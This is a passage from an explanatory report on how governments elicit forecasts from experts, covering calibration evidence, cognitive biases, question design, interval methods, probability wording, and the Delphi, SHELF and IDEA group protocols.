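More specialised forecasters also had trouble. In mid-March 2020, 18 American experts in modelling infectious diseases predicted how many cases the United States would have reported by 29 March. Their combined forecast gave an 80% chance that the number would be between 10,500 and 81,500. It was 139,061, which was higher than the highest estimates of 15 of the 18 experts. Their range for deaths by the end of the year, 195,000 to 1.2 million, did include the eventual total of 379,705. Two weeks after that forecast, scientists in the US administration announced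 a high-end estimate of only 240,000 deaths.

People who advise governments on security are overconfident about yes-or-no questions too. Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners while they were studying at four defence colleges. Each person read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each one was true. Most of the statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements given a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those given a 10% chance were true 32% of the time.

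The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, so the typical official would have done better by answering "50%" to everything. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence cancelled out that knowledge. Friedman points out that these were quick answers to a survey, and that officials put more effort into real decisions. But officials in a crisis often have to rely on their first impressions too.

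### Why experts are too sure

Psychologists have proposed two mental habits as causes of overconfidence. The first is anchoring, the tendency to start from a number and adjust too little. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, then asked them what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. When the wheel stopped at 10, the median guess was 25%. When it stopped at 65, the median guess was 45%.

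An expert's own best guess can have the same effect. Someone who first estimates 30,000 deaths may then adjust only a little up and down from that figure and give too narrow a range, so Morgan asks for the extremes first. Recchia and colleagues asked for the best estimate first, and they acknowledge that this may have made everyone in their survey look more overconfident.

Anchoring may also explain an apparent mistake in Tetlock's 25-year forecasts. If a country has a 10% chance of going nuclear in any five-year period, its chance of staying non-nuclear for 25 years is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so its chance of going nuclear in that time is 41%. Most forecasters who gave 10% or more for the first five years did not raise their later estimates as much as this calculation requires. They may have stayed too close to their first number, or they may have expected the danger to fall over time, in which case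 they made no arithmetic mistake.

The other habit, which psychologists call availability, is judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Morgan's colleague did this when he estimated the drive to the airport and forgot the day he missed his flight. Experts who build a range from the cases they remember will leave out those they have forgotten and anything that has never happened to them.

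But forgetting can't be the whole explanation. Morgan usually interviews experts alongside a junior researcher who has just reviewed the literature and can point out when an answer conflicts with published work. Sometimes the expert admits to having forgotten that work. More often, Morgan says, the expert knows about it and distrusts it, perhaps doubting how the group that published it calibrates its instruments.

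Experts may also be overconfident because they want a particular outcome. Burgman (2026) lists this "motivational bias" with anchoring and availability in slides for a talk. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* reports forecasts by the scientists in charge of trials, who knew more about their own trials than anyone else but also had the most reason to hope they would go well. On average, they gave a 72% chance that a trial would close on time, and 13% of the trials did. Their Brier score on that question was 0.52, about twice as bad as always saying 50%.

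Confidence also brings attention. In Tetlock's hypothetical example, a television producer picks an expert who is sure that Saudi Arabia will have a fundamentalist coup over one who explains at length why things will probably stay the same. Recchia and colleagues report that, in research by Tetlock and others, experts were more overconfident the more often they advised policy makers, consulted for government or business, and gave interviews. Being in demand may make experts overconfident, or overconfident experts may seek out the work. Either way, the advisers who reach a minister are likely to be more overconfident than those who don't.

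### Experts who are not sure enough

Some experts are very well calibrated, and researchers usually cite weather forecasters, experienced bridge players and people who bet on horse races as examples. Others are less confident than they should be. The best evidence of this comes from the intelligence profession, which has a reputation for overconfidence.

Mandel and Barnes collected 1,514 forecasts from reports that fifteen analysts wrote between 2005 and 2011 for a Canadian government intelligence unit covering the Middle East and Africa. The internal versions of the reports gave a probability for each forecast, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war in the next six months. Two outside experts then worked out what had happened.

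The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their Brier score was 0.074, where 0 is perfect. Someone who knew the overall frequency of the events and gave it as every forecast would have scored 0.24, so the analysts did not score well just by predicting that rare events wouldn't happen. Their forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best of Tetlock's experts. The analysts were also well calibrated, and their calibration errors came mainly from underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they said, and events they called unlikely happened less often. When Mandel and Barnes made the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 75% to 90%, the typical gap between the probabilities and how often the events happened fell from about 13 percentage points to about 5.

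The analysts may have scored well partly because they write their own forecasts and can leave out questions that look hopeless, whereas Tetlock's experts had to answer whatever he asked. Mandel and Barnes also excluded forecasts whose outcomes were ambiguous and those worded vaguely, with terms such as "could". When they included the vague ones and treated each as a 50% probability, the score rose only to 0.097. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a later study of 3,622 forecasts, again found underconfidence, and found no support for the idea that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy.

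These results are hard to reconcile with Friedman's. This must be partly because he tested quick personal answers, whereas the Canadian forecasts had gone through managers and often colleagues before they appeared in a report. The type of question matters too. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts on the populations of large cities, before and after an online course in calibration. When the analysts gave ranges that they were supposed to be 90% sure contained a city's population, they were badly overconfident. Averaged over the two tests, only about 56% of the ranges contained the answer. When they judged whether statements comparing two cities were true, they were underconfident by about 12 percentage points.

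It makes little sense to call an expert overconfident in general, because the same adviser may be too cautious when a minister asks whether something will happen and far too confident when asked to estimate a number.

Climate scientists may have been cautious in a different way. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had more often underestimated the effects of warming than exaggerated them. They blamed scientific norms of restraint and scepticism, which make a dramatic prediction feel less respectable than a mild one, and called the result "erring on the side of least drama". A panel that errs this way can still be overconfident, because its range of predictions may be too narrow as well as too low. A government that relies on such a range will be unprepared for the worst outcomes.

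Mandel and Barnes think underconfidence does less harm than overconfidence in most intelligence work, because it at least means the analysts know more than they realise. It is still harmful, because a minister who hears that an attack is 75% likely may wait for more information when the analyst's record would justify a forecast of 90% and immediate action.

### What skill depends on

Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein disagreed for years about expert intuition. In a 2009 paper, they agreed that experts can develop reliable intuitions if their field has regular patterns and they have had enough practice and feedback to learn them.

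Experts need regular patterns to predict accurately, which explains many of the results above. Weather systems obey the same physics every week, while coups and secessions are rare and each has its own causes. Someone can know a great deal about a country's politics and still have no basis for predicting its next government. Morgan advises people to ask whether any predictive expertise exists before they consult experts, and he is more doubtful that it does the more an outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave.

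Feedback also has to come quickly and be hard to explain away. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained. Mandel and Barnes suggest that doctors get less useful feedback, because if the patient recovers, nobody asks whether the original forecast was any good. Policy advisers are often worse off. The effects of a pension reform may appear after the adviser has retired, and if a minister acts on a warning and no disaster follows, nobody can be sure whether the warning was right. Friedman cites earlier work in which Tetlock found that experts took full credit for their successes and explained away their failures.

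Training seems to help make up for the missing feedback. Friedman gave some of his officials a short text saying that earlier participants had been overconfident, and they spent an average of two minutes on it. They scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who had not seen the text. Nearly all of the improvement came from being less certain, and their score was still worse than they would have got by answering "50%" to every question.

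The longer course that Kelly and Mandel tested had the same limitation. It improved the analysts' ranges, where they had been overconfident, but made them even more underconfident about the true-or-false statements. They had mostly learned to be less sure of everything. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that agencies will get vaguer assessments if they tell analysts to beware of overconfidence without checking whether those analysts are overconfident. An organisation has to find out whether its experts are overconfident or underconfident, on the kinds of questions it asks them, before it tries to correct them.

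The evidence on accountability is weaker. Mandel and Barnes suggest that it explains why their analysts did much better than Tetlock's experts. The analysts had to defend each forecast to their managers and to sceptical readers across government, whereas Tetlock's experts knew that he would analyse their answers anonymously. Laboratory experiments have also found that people are less overconfident when they expect to justify their judgements. But the analysts in Kelly and Mandel's study were underconfident about true-or-false statements even though almost nothing depended on their answers, so fear of blame can't be the only cause of underconfidence. It also matters what experts are judged on. A television pundit answers to viewers, who may prefer a confident mistake to a dull but accurate forecast.

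Governments could provide some of this feedback and accountability by recording their advisers' predictions and checking them later. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence organisations do not do this, and so do not know how accurate their forecasts are. According to Friedman, American agencies have traditionally resisted the idea because the results might expose analysts to too much criticism. Every group of officials he surveyed told him this kind of feedback was new to them.

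## Choosing the experts and wording the question

Few governments keep these records, so officials who need an answer this month usually have to choose experts without knowing how accurate they are. They can still decide which parts of a field to hear from and exactly what to ask, and both choices affect the answers they get.

### Covering the field

Morgan looks for experts from every major school of thought because he wants the group to show the range of responsible judgement in the field. He isn't trying to mirror a population, as an opinion pollster would.

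Suppose 18 of the 20 specialists on an ice sheet think it will melt slowly, and the other two have published reasons for thinking it could collapse. An official who picks five at random has a 55% chance of getting neither dissenter, and the minister may then never hear about a possible collapse. Morgan would make sure to include a dissenter. But nobody can then read the group as a poll. One dissenter in five gives the minority view twice the weight it has among the specialists, so a simple average of the five answers could mislead.

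Morgan finds the schools of thought by reading the literature and using his own judgement, though he says more formal methods exist. This gives the organiser a lot of power, because the organiser has to decide which dissenters are responsible. When Walter Froggatt warned about the cane toad, other scientists thought he was incurably biased, and an organiser who trusted them would have left him out.

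The group doesn't have to be large. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, report that the usual advice is four to ten experts. In a very small group, one odd answer can shift the average a lot, and beyond about 12 people, each extra expert adds very little. They also recommend mixing ages, genders and levels of experience, in the hope of finding people who think differently, but they say nobody has established how much variety is enough.

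Asking experts to suggest other experts can work against this. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) describes an exercise in which 76 people predicted events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as how many turtles would be found stranded. The organisers also asked participants to nominate experts on the reef, and they named 85 men and 37 women. When asked for people who might have some insight but would not count as experts, they named 37 men and 31 women. There was no shortage of women to ask, since 36 of the 76 participants were women.

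### Keeping experts to what they know

Sutherland and Burgman want experts to stay well within their own areas, although Tetlock found that specialists forecast politics little better than experts from other fields. Specialists have a clearer advantage on questions of fact, such as how a disease behaves in cattle, and governments ask many such questions.

An organiser can divide a problem so that nobody has to answer outside their field. *Health Opportunity Costs* examined how much health patients lose when a health service spends its money on something else. It first questioned clinicians about their own disease areas, then gave their answers to policy experts, who made the broader judgements.

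Experts don't always accept such limits. *Opening the research agenda for selection of hot spots* describes how researchers in Belgium compared nine places where they might test people for pollutants. They recruited environmental and health scientists, policy experts and social scientists from outside the project, and asked each to judge only their own subject. But the natural scientists on the research team argued that they had enough expertise to judge the public health and research aspects themselves, and they got their way.

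Questionnaires can also push experts outside their field by giving them no way to decline. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, which concerned two flame retardants, experts could mark an answer "very low confidence" but could not say that the question was outside their expertise. They complained that the difference was very important. A minister who sees only "very low confidence" cannot tell whether a toxicologist has studied the chemical for years and still finds the evidence unclear, or has never studied it.

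An expert has to know the subject, apply that knowledge to a new situation and express the result as a number. But *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends putting knowledge of the subject ahead of training in statistics when choosing experts. Organisers can train the experts in probability before the session, although Hanea and colleagues say there is little evidence on how much this helps.

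Organisers should also ask experts what they stand to gain or lose. Excluding everyone with an interest may be impossible, since the people who know most about the cost of a new reactor often work for companies that hope to sell one. Wintle and colleagues, in Sutherland's collection, recommend disclosure because it lets the other experts consider a person's agenda when questioning their argument. Disclosure doesn't make anyone less biased, and it works best if the group includes people with opposing interests. Hanea and colleagues add that the people who design and run the session should preferably have no stake in the decision.

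### A question with one right answer

Sutherland's loose question in the University of Cambridge's article, "How many diseased animals are there in the area?", leaves more open than which animals to count. It doesn't specify the disease, the area or the date either. Officials in a hurry can easily send out questions like this. A better version might be:

> At noon on 1 March, how many live cattle within the boundaries of the district would test positive for foot-and-mouth virus if vets took a throat sample from every one?

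This version leaves out sheep and pigs, which also catch the disease. It includes animals whose infection nobody has noticed, and it counts a recovered animal only if its sample is still positive. There is only one correct number, and a good enough survey could get close to it, although nobody is going to sample every cow in the district.

Rewriting the question also makes the minister decide what the number is for, because the original could have meant either of two counts. Officials need to know how many animals are infectious to work out how fast the disease will spread. To work out how much compensation to pay farmers, they may also need to count animals that have died or recovered.

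The *Reference Case Methods* recommend asking experts about quantities they might observe directly. For example, a vet could estimate how many cows fall ill on an infected farm.

Even a precise question can push experts towards an answer. Wintle and colleagues report that experts give inconsistent estimates when one version of a question asks how many animals will die and another asks how many will survive, so they suggest mentioning both possibilities. They also prefer "3 in 100" to "0.03", because people make fewer mistakes with frequencies. Experts' estimates can also stay too close to any background figures they are shown, so Hemming and colleagues gave past data only where it was already public and the question would have been unclear without it.

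Organisers should try out their questions first, although this won't catch every problem. The agencies that collect data on the reef checked Hemming and colleagues' questions for clarity, but two were still ambiguous. One was about the number of days the water would be warmer than 28°C, and it was unclear whether a day would count if the water passed 28°C for only an hour.

Experts also misread questions that are clear. Another question asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, divers would count on average in each two-minute survey of a reef. One participant answered 60, then corrected this to 0.6 after seeing the other answers. The true figure was 0.14. If the organisers had averaged the first answers, this mistake would have outweighed everyone else's estimates. *Policy relevant results from an expert elicitation on the health risks of phthalates* reports that experts asked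 about these chemicals, which are used to soften plastics, complained that one questionnaire was hard to interpret and gave them no room to explain their answers. A comment box beside each question is easy to add and would help organisers find such mistakes.

### Morgan's interview

Before Morgan asks his colleague how long the drive to the airport will take, he divides the journey into the walk to the car, the drive, and the walk to the gate, and considers each separately. He also specifies normal traffic, with no major accident, ice storm or presidential motorcade.

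Morgan then asks for the longest time the drive could take and challenges the answer, which leads the colleague to remember his missed flight. By the time Morgan asks for the shortest time, the colleague has learned to expect a challenge and works out his answer step by step.

Next Morgan asks for the probability that the drive will take less or more than particular times. Each answer gives him a point on a curve showing how likely the drive is to be over within a given time. The colleague's curve starts at 0% at 25 minutes and rises to 35% at 40 minutes, 98% at 60 and 100% at 65. With a few more points, Morgan can take the times at which the curve reaches 5% and 95% as the ends of a 90% interval. He asks for a best estimate only at the end.

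For complicated subjects, Morgan's team often gives experts a set of cards, each naming something that might affect the answer. The experts sort the cards by how strong the effect is, then sort them again by how much uncertainty each factor adds. The two orders can be very different. For example, distance has a large effect on how long it takes to reach an airport, but it adds almost no uncertainty because anyone can look it up, while traffic adds a lot.

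Morgan asks for the best estimate last so that the colleague doesn't anchor on it and give too narrow a range. This is standard advice, but the evidence for it is weak.

Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, tested whether it matters if people give their best estimate before or after their range. In three experiments, 550 members of the public answered questions such as what percentage of an adult's bones are in the head. Their best estimates were wrong by about 22 percentage points on average when they came first and 20 when they came last, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of nine tests. The order made no significant difference to how wide the ranges were or how often they contained the right answer.

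Earlier results conflict on whether experts should give their best estimate before or after their range. Block and Harper found in 1991 that people gave better ranges when they wrote down a best estimate first. Wintle and colleagues cite a 2004 paper by Soll and Klayman in support of asking for it last, but Mandel and colleagues point out that when Soll and Klayman varied the order in one experiment, it made no difference to how often the ranges contained the right answer.

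None of these experiments tested Morgan's full interview, and his challenges may matter more than the order of his questions. Wintle and colleagues describe a 1980 experiment in which people became better calibrated when they had to give reasons they might be wrong. Soll and Klayman also found less overconfidence when people gave a lower and an upper limit separately than when they gave a single range. Asking for the best estimate last does no apparent harm, but an interviewer who does only that probably omits the most useful part of Morgan's interview.

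### The four-step question

Organisers often have to send out a questionnaire because they can't interview every expert. A common format, which is also part of the IDEA protocol for running groups, asks four questions about each quantity:

1. What is the lowest it could realistically be?
2. What is the highest it could realistically be?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest figures?

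The last step is unusual because most organisers tell the expert how sure to be, for example by asking for a 90% interval. People are bad at following this instruction. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes an experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen in which people gave ranges that were supposed to have a 90% chance of containing a figure such as the population of Spain. The same people later estimated that only about 50% of their ranges would be right. People tend to give ranges of about the same width whatever level of confidence the organiser asks for. It may therefore be better to let experts give the range that comes naturally and then ask how much they trust it.

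*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) tested this in three small studies with 79 participants in all. Epidemiologists and public health experts predicted rates of infectious disease, and ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. After the researchers converted the ranges to 80% confidence, 68% of them contained the true value, so the experts were still overconfident, though less so than in earlier research.

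Comparisons with earlier research are unreliable, because the questions may have been easier. Two of the studies also compared the four-step question with a three-step version, in which the organisers set the level of confidence. The four-step version did better by about 0.6 of a standard deviation, a moderate effect. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be very large or close to zero.

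Mandel and colleagues also used the four questions. When they converted their participants' ranges to 80% confidence, between 62% and 67% contained the right answer, so there was a lot of overconfidence even with the fourth step. The study had no three-step group for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether the fourth step helped.

*More-Or-Less Elicitation* tested a computer program that works out a person's range from a series of choices instead of asking for it directly. In four experiments, the program greatly reduced overconfidence compared with eight methods that asked for direct estimates.

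### Stretching a range

If one expert is 60% confident in their range and another is 90% confident in theirs, the ranges aren't directly comparable, so the organisers convert them to the same level of confidence.

Suppose a vet says that the district has between 20 and 100 infected cattle, with a best guess of 50, and is 60% confident in that range. To widen the range to 90% confidence, the organisers multiply the distance between the best guess and each limit by 90/60, or 1.5.

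- Lower limit: 50 − (50 − 20) × 1.5 = 50 − 45 = 5
- Upper limit: 50 + (100 − 50) × 1.5 = 50 + 75 = 125

The vet's 90% interval is now 5 to 125. This calculation assumes that the range widens in proportion to the vet's confidence. Taken literally, that would make the vet 100% certain that the number of cattle was between 0 and 133.

Few people's uncertainty stops so abruptly. If the vet's uncertainty followed a bell curve on each side of the best guess, the limits would have to be almost twice as far from it. The upper limit would be about 148, and the lower would be below zero, which is impossible for a number of cattle. The simple method can also produce impossible limits, which Hemming and colleagues replace with the nearest sensible value.

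They defend the simple method because the stretched ranges are mainly there to let experts compare answers in a discussion, and because, they say, more elaborate methods produce much the same picture. Each expert can also see and change their own stretched range. The method seems reasonable for a discussion, but not for a minister who cares most about the worst case, because the outer limits then come partly from the organisers' arithmetic. Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022), in *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*, also warn that the conversion makes it harder to judge how well calibrated an expert is.

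Stretching the ranges to 80% confidence probably doesn't explain why Mandel and colleagues' participants did so badly. They were about 74% confident in their ranges on average, so most ranges needed only a little stretching.

### Words and numbers

Many advisers avoid this arithmetic by using words such as "likely". Morgan describes an exercise in which a few senior scientists on the executive committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board gave numerical meanings to words proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines. The lowest probability that they would call "likely" varied by a factor of about 10,000, which is the ratio of 50% to 0.005%. The highest probability that they would call "not likely" varied by a factor of more than 100,000. The two terms overlapped, so one adviser's "likely" could be another's "not likely". A minister reading their report could not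 have known what each of them meant.

Some organisations have tried to solve this by giving each word an official meaning. The table shows the scales used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the US intelligence agencies.

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
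| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

The scales define terms differently. An event with a 60% chance is "likely" to an American intelligence analyst but only "about as likely as not" to the IPCC. The IPCC's categories also overlap, so both "likely" and "very likely" correctly describe an event with a 95% chance.

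Readers often don't follow these scales. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, gave IPCC sentences to people in 24 countries. Participants tended to interpret the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, reading "very likely" as less likely and "very unlikely" as more likely. Their answers came closer to the official meanings when the sentence gave the numerical range next to the word, and once the range is there, the word adds little.

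An expert who can't choose between 65% and 75% can say "about 70%", or give both figures. This addresses the usual objection to numbers, which is that they give a false impression of precision. An expert who says "likely" instead is no more precise, hides the uncertainty, and leaves each reader to guess a number. Numerical forecasts can also contain real information, as those of the Canadian analysts Mandel and Barnes studied did.

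Experts may have other reasons for preferring words to numbers. At a conference reported by the Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Tetlock said that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance, which protects the adviser from being proved wrong. He thinks well-known experts gain little from giving numbers, because they can lose status if they do badly and at best keep it. But not all experts want this protection. Officials who monitor the Great Barrier Reef have used grades from "very good" to "very poor" because they thought these more practical. Hemming and colleagues report feedback suggesting that many of the experts would prefer something more detailed that includes their uncertainty.

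The objection is stronger for events that can happen only once. If an expert gives a range for the number of infected cattle, a survey can show whether it was right. But if an expert says that the chance of a coup this year is between 20% and 40%, the range can't be checked, whether or not a coup happens. Hanea and colleagues still recommend asking for both limits, because experts may then think about why the chance could be higher or lower, but they admit that researchers haven't tested this idea enough. They would use only the best estimate in later calculations. Some experts will have no basis for any number, so the form should let them say so.

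## Running a group of experts

Once the experts return their forms, the organiser has several answers, but the minister usually wants one. The organiser can average the answers or bring the experts together to debate them. Averaging is quicker and works better than most people expect.

### Why averaging works

Suppose 60 cattle in a district have foot-and-mouth disease, and four vets estimate 30, 50, 70 and 110. Their errors are 30, 10, 10 and 50, an average of 25. But the average of their estimates is 65, an error of only 5, which is smaller than any single vet's because the overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel out.

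Now suppose none of the vets knows that an infected herd passed through the local market, and they estimate 20, 30, 35 and 45. The average is 32.5, which is off by 27.5. This is the same as the vets' average error, because all the estimates are too low and their errors don't cancel out. These estimates are also closer together than the first four, so the minister may trust them more.

Real errors are usually partly shared and partly private. Suppose each vet is typically wrong by 10 cattle, with a shared part of 6 and a private part of 8. (Independent errors add up as squares, and 6² + 8² = 10².) Averaging leaves the shared part unchanged but divides the private part by the square root of the number of vets. Four vets reduce the typical error to 7.2 and sixteen reduce it to 6.3, but no number of vets can bring it below 6. An organiser who has four vets would therefore do better to add a fifth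 whose mistakes are different than to add fifty more like the first four.

Hemming and colleagues found a similar limit in their exercise on the Great Barrier Reef. The averaged answers of all 58 people who completed it were no more accurate than those of a typical group of five to nine.

### What goes wrong in a meeting

Experts don't share information when their estimates are simply averaged. If one vet knows about the market, her high estimate raises the average only a little, whereas in a meeting she could tell the others, who could then correct theirs. But ordinary meetings have their own problems.

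The first number anyone mentions can anchor later estimates, as a number from a wheel of fortune did in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. Anthony O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, found that even a number in a question anchored the answers of people who took his courses, so a number from a respected colleague can probably do the same.

Status and personality also matter. Junior experts may defer to senior ones, two or three people who think alike can take over, and the group may overlook someone quiet. The people who get the most attention are not always the best judges. Participants in the reef exercise had mostly nominated men as experts. The experts' ranges were supposed to contain the right answer 80% of the time. The men's typically did so 61% of the time and the women's 81%, though the women's ranges were slightly wider.

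Some people keep their doubts to themselves. The psychologist Irving Janis used the word "groupthink" for a group's tendency to discuss only ideas all its members will find acceptable. Everyone then takes the silence for agreement, and the group becomes overconfident. Asking for consensus can make this worse. According to Hemming and colleagues, both the IPCC and the International Union for Conservation of Nature have told experts to reach consensus, with little or no advice on how to do it.

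Researchers have developed several procedures that let experts share information with less of this pressure. Three common ones are Delphi, SHELF and IDEA.

### Delphi

Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and others developed the Delphi method at RAND, a research organisation in California, in the 1950s and 1960s. They wanted experts to learn from each other without meeting. A photograph in INFORMS's *Norman C. Dalkey oversees a Delphi Experiment* shows the participants in separate cubicles.

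*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires. The experts first answer privately. The organiser then tells them the range that contains the middle half of the answers, and invites anyone outside it to reconsider or defend their answer. The experts see this feedback without names and answer again. The group's final answer is a statistic, such as the median.

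*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that the answers usually moved closer together with each round. The experts may have persuaded one another, or those with outlying estimates may have moved towards the middle to avoid the work of defending them. The vet who knows about the market, for example, has to write a defence of her estimate, while the experts in the middle can simply repeat theirs.

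Agreement at the end of a Delphi exercise doesn't show that the answer is right. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) says that the method supports a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger". *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) found definitions of consensus that ranged from 51% to 80% agreement. The European Food Safety Authority's version of Delphi doesn't need a definition of consensus, because it stops after a fixed number of rounds and combines the answers by formula.

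### SHELF

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, brings the experts together with a trained facilitator. O'Hagan, who helped develop it, describes a one-day workshop he ran in 2014 for a project commissioned by the UK Department of Health. The department wanted to know how much long-term illness, such as diabetes and heart disease, there would be among people over 85 in 2035. Statisticians already had good figures for the current rate of illness and reasonable population projections, so O'Hagan asked the experts only how much the rate would change.

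The five experts included a director of public health, an epidemiologist and a statistician. They spent the morning on training, a practice question and a dossier of the evidence. In the afternoon they went through these steps:

1. Each expert privately wrote down the lowest and highest plausible values. O'Hagan asked them to imagine hearing that the true value was just outside this range. If they could believe it, they had to widen the range.
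2. Each expert privately chose a middle value, with the truth equally likely to be above or below it, and then split each half into two equally likely parts.
3. O'Hagan showed everyone the answers, and the experts explained their differences, using the dossier where they could.
4. The group agreed on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after seeing the answers and hearing the discussion.
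5. Software fitted a probability curve to the agreed answers, and the experts checked it.

The imaginary observer lets experts agree on a group answer without giving up their own opinions. They only have to decide how much weight a fair-minded outsider would give each argument. O'Hagan says that in his experience the experts have always reached agreement. This is impressive but slightly worrying, because a procedure that always ends in agreement may hide a serious dispute from the minister.

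O'Hagan's own workshop shows how hard this is to check. The group gave a 20% chance that the rate of illness would rise by more than 4%, although only one of the five experts had privately put the chance below 25%. O'Hagan says he questioned this and the experts had reasons, but nobody wrote them down.

He also advises organisers not to invite people whose opinions are too fixed to reach agreement, and suggests that such people submit their views in writing instead. This probably makes for a better discussion, but it might also have excluded Walter Froggatt, who was right about the cane toad.

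### IDEA

Burgman and his colleagues developed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). The experts study the question and answer it privately, usually in the four-step format. The organiser shows them everyone's answers without names, and a facilitator leads a discussion of the evidence and of what the question means. The experts answer again in private, and the organiser averages these second answers.

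IDEA doesn't require experts to agree, so they can change their answers without admitting it to the group or keep them without starting a quarrel. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that researchers have used IDEA to predict which scientific findings will replicate, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies it to risks from AI.

| | Delphi | SHELF | IDEA |
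|---|---|---|---|
| How experts exchange reasons | In writing, without names | Face to face, with a facilitator | In person or remotely, with a facilitator |
| Who gives the final answers | Each expert, privately | The group, together | Each expert, privately |
| How the organiser gets one answer | Median or average | The group agrees on it | Average |
| Main danger | Experts move to the middle without being persuaded | Experts feel pressure to agree | Experts stick to their first answers |

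O'Hagan objects to averaging because the result isn't anybody's opinion. If two vets think there are no infected cattle left and three think there are 100, the average is 60, which none of them believes. This matters if the minister wants to know what a reasonable person would think. But an average can still be the best estimate available, as 65 was in the first example, even though none of the four vets believed it.

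### Does discussion make experts more accurate?

The reef exercise is a fairly good test of IDEA, because the participants made predictions that Hemming and colleagues could later check. The researchers randomly divided 76 people into eight groups. Participants received their group's answers and comments, discussed them by email for ten days and then answered again. Eighteen people dropped out before the second round. The researchers had to exclude one of the 14 questions, about stranded turtles, because the authorities changed how they collected the data.

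The table gives the median results. On the error scale, 0 is perfect and the worst possible score is about 0.3.

| | Individual's error | Group's error | Group ranges containing the right answer (target 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 0.042 | 0.032 | 69% |
| Second round | 0.035 | 0.027 | 77% |

The two rounds of IDEA reduced the error from 0.042 for a typical individual to 0.027 for a typical group. About two-thirds of that improvement came from averaging the first answers, before any discussion. The ranges improved by 8 percentage points, which is only one extra question out of 13.

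Discussion seems to have helped individuals more than groups. Of the 44 people who changed any of their best estimates, 36 became more accurate overall. Some of the largest gains came from clearing up misunderstandings, as with the participant who had predicted 60 starfish. But when a group's average changed, it improved only 52% of the time, little better than chance.

There was also no control group that answered twice without feedback or discussion, so people may have improved just from answering a second time. Hemming and colleagues cite earlier trials, including some by Burgman and Hanea, in which individuals also improved after discussions meant to clarify the question and test the evidence. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* adds that IDEA did well in early comparisons with prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen.

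Hemming and colleagues found little sign of groupthink. If anything, participants were too attached to their first answers and typically changed only three of their 13 best estimates.

### More agreement and more doubt

*Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks* (Singh, Sinner and colleagues, 2017) is a New Zealand study of how discussion affects experts' certainty. In interviews, experts chose the most important threats to fisheries, shellfish farming, recreation and wildlife in two bays. They scored the damage from each threat between 0 and 1, giving a best estimate and a range. They then discussed the threats at a workshop and privately scored them again.

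The researchers had thought of four things that could happen:

| | Ranges become narrower | Ranges become wider |
|---|---|---|
| **Best estimates move closer together** | Groupthink | Better understanding, with more awareness of uncertainty |
| **Best estimates move further apart** | Polarisation into rival camps | General loss of confidence |

Fourteen experts answered both before and after the workshop. Their best estimates moved closer to the average by 0.04 to 0.08, depending on the subject, and their ranges widened by 0.09 to 0.16. Singh and colleagues considered this combination the most favourable result.

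This is partly because the experts had been using different names for the same problem. In the interviews, some blamed farming and others forestry or land clearing, but many were worried about the soil that all of these wash into the sea. At the workshop they agreed to call the threat sedimentation.

The results are evidence against groupthink, because groupthink should have made the experts more certain. They don't show that the experts became more accurate, because nobody knows the true scores, and wider ranges are an improvement only if the first ones were too narrow. The study also had no control group, and the experts saw a summary of the earlier answers at the workshop, which may have brought their answers closer together even without discussion.

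### Feedback and training

The *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* tested feedback in a randomised experiment. Participants learned about an imaginary medical treatment from simulated data, so the researchers could work out what each ought to believe. They then saw a summary of a group's answers and could revise their own. Those who did so were no more or less accurate than those who did not.

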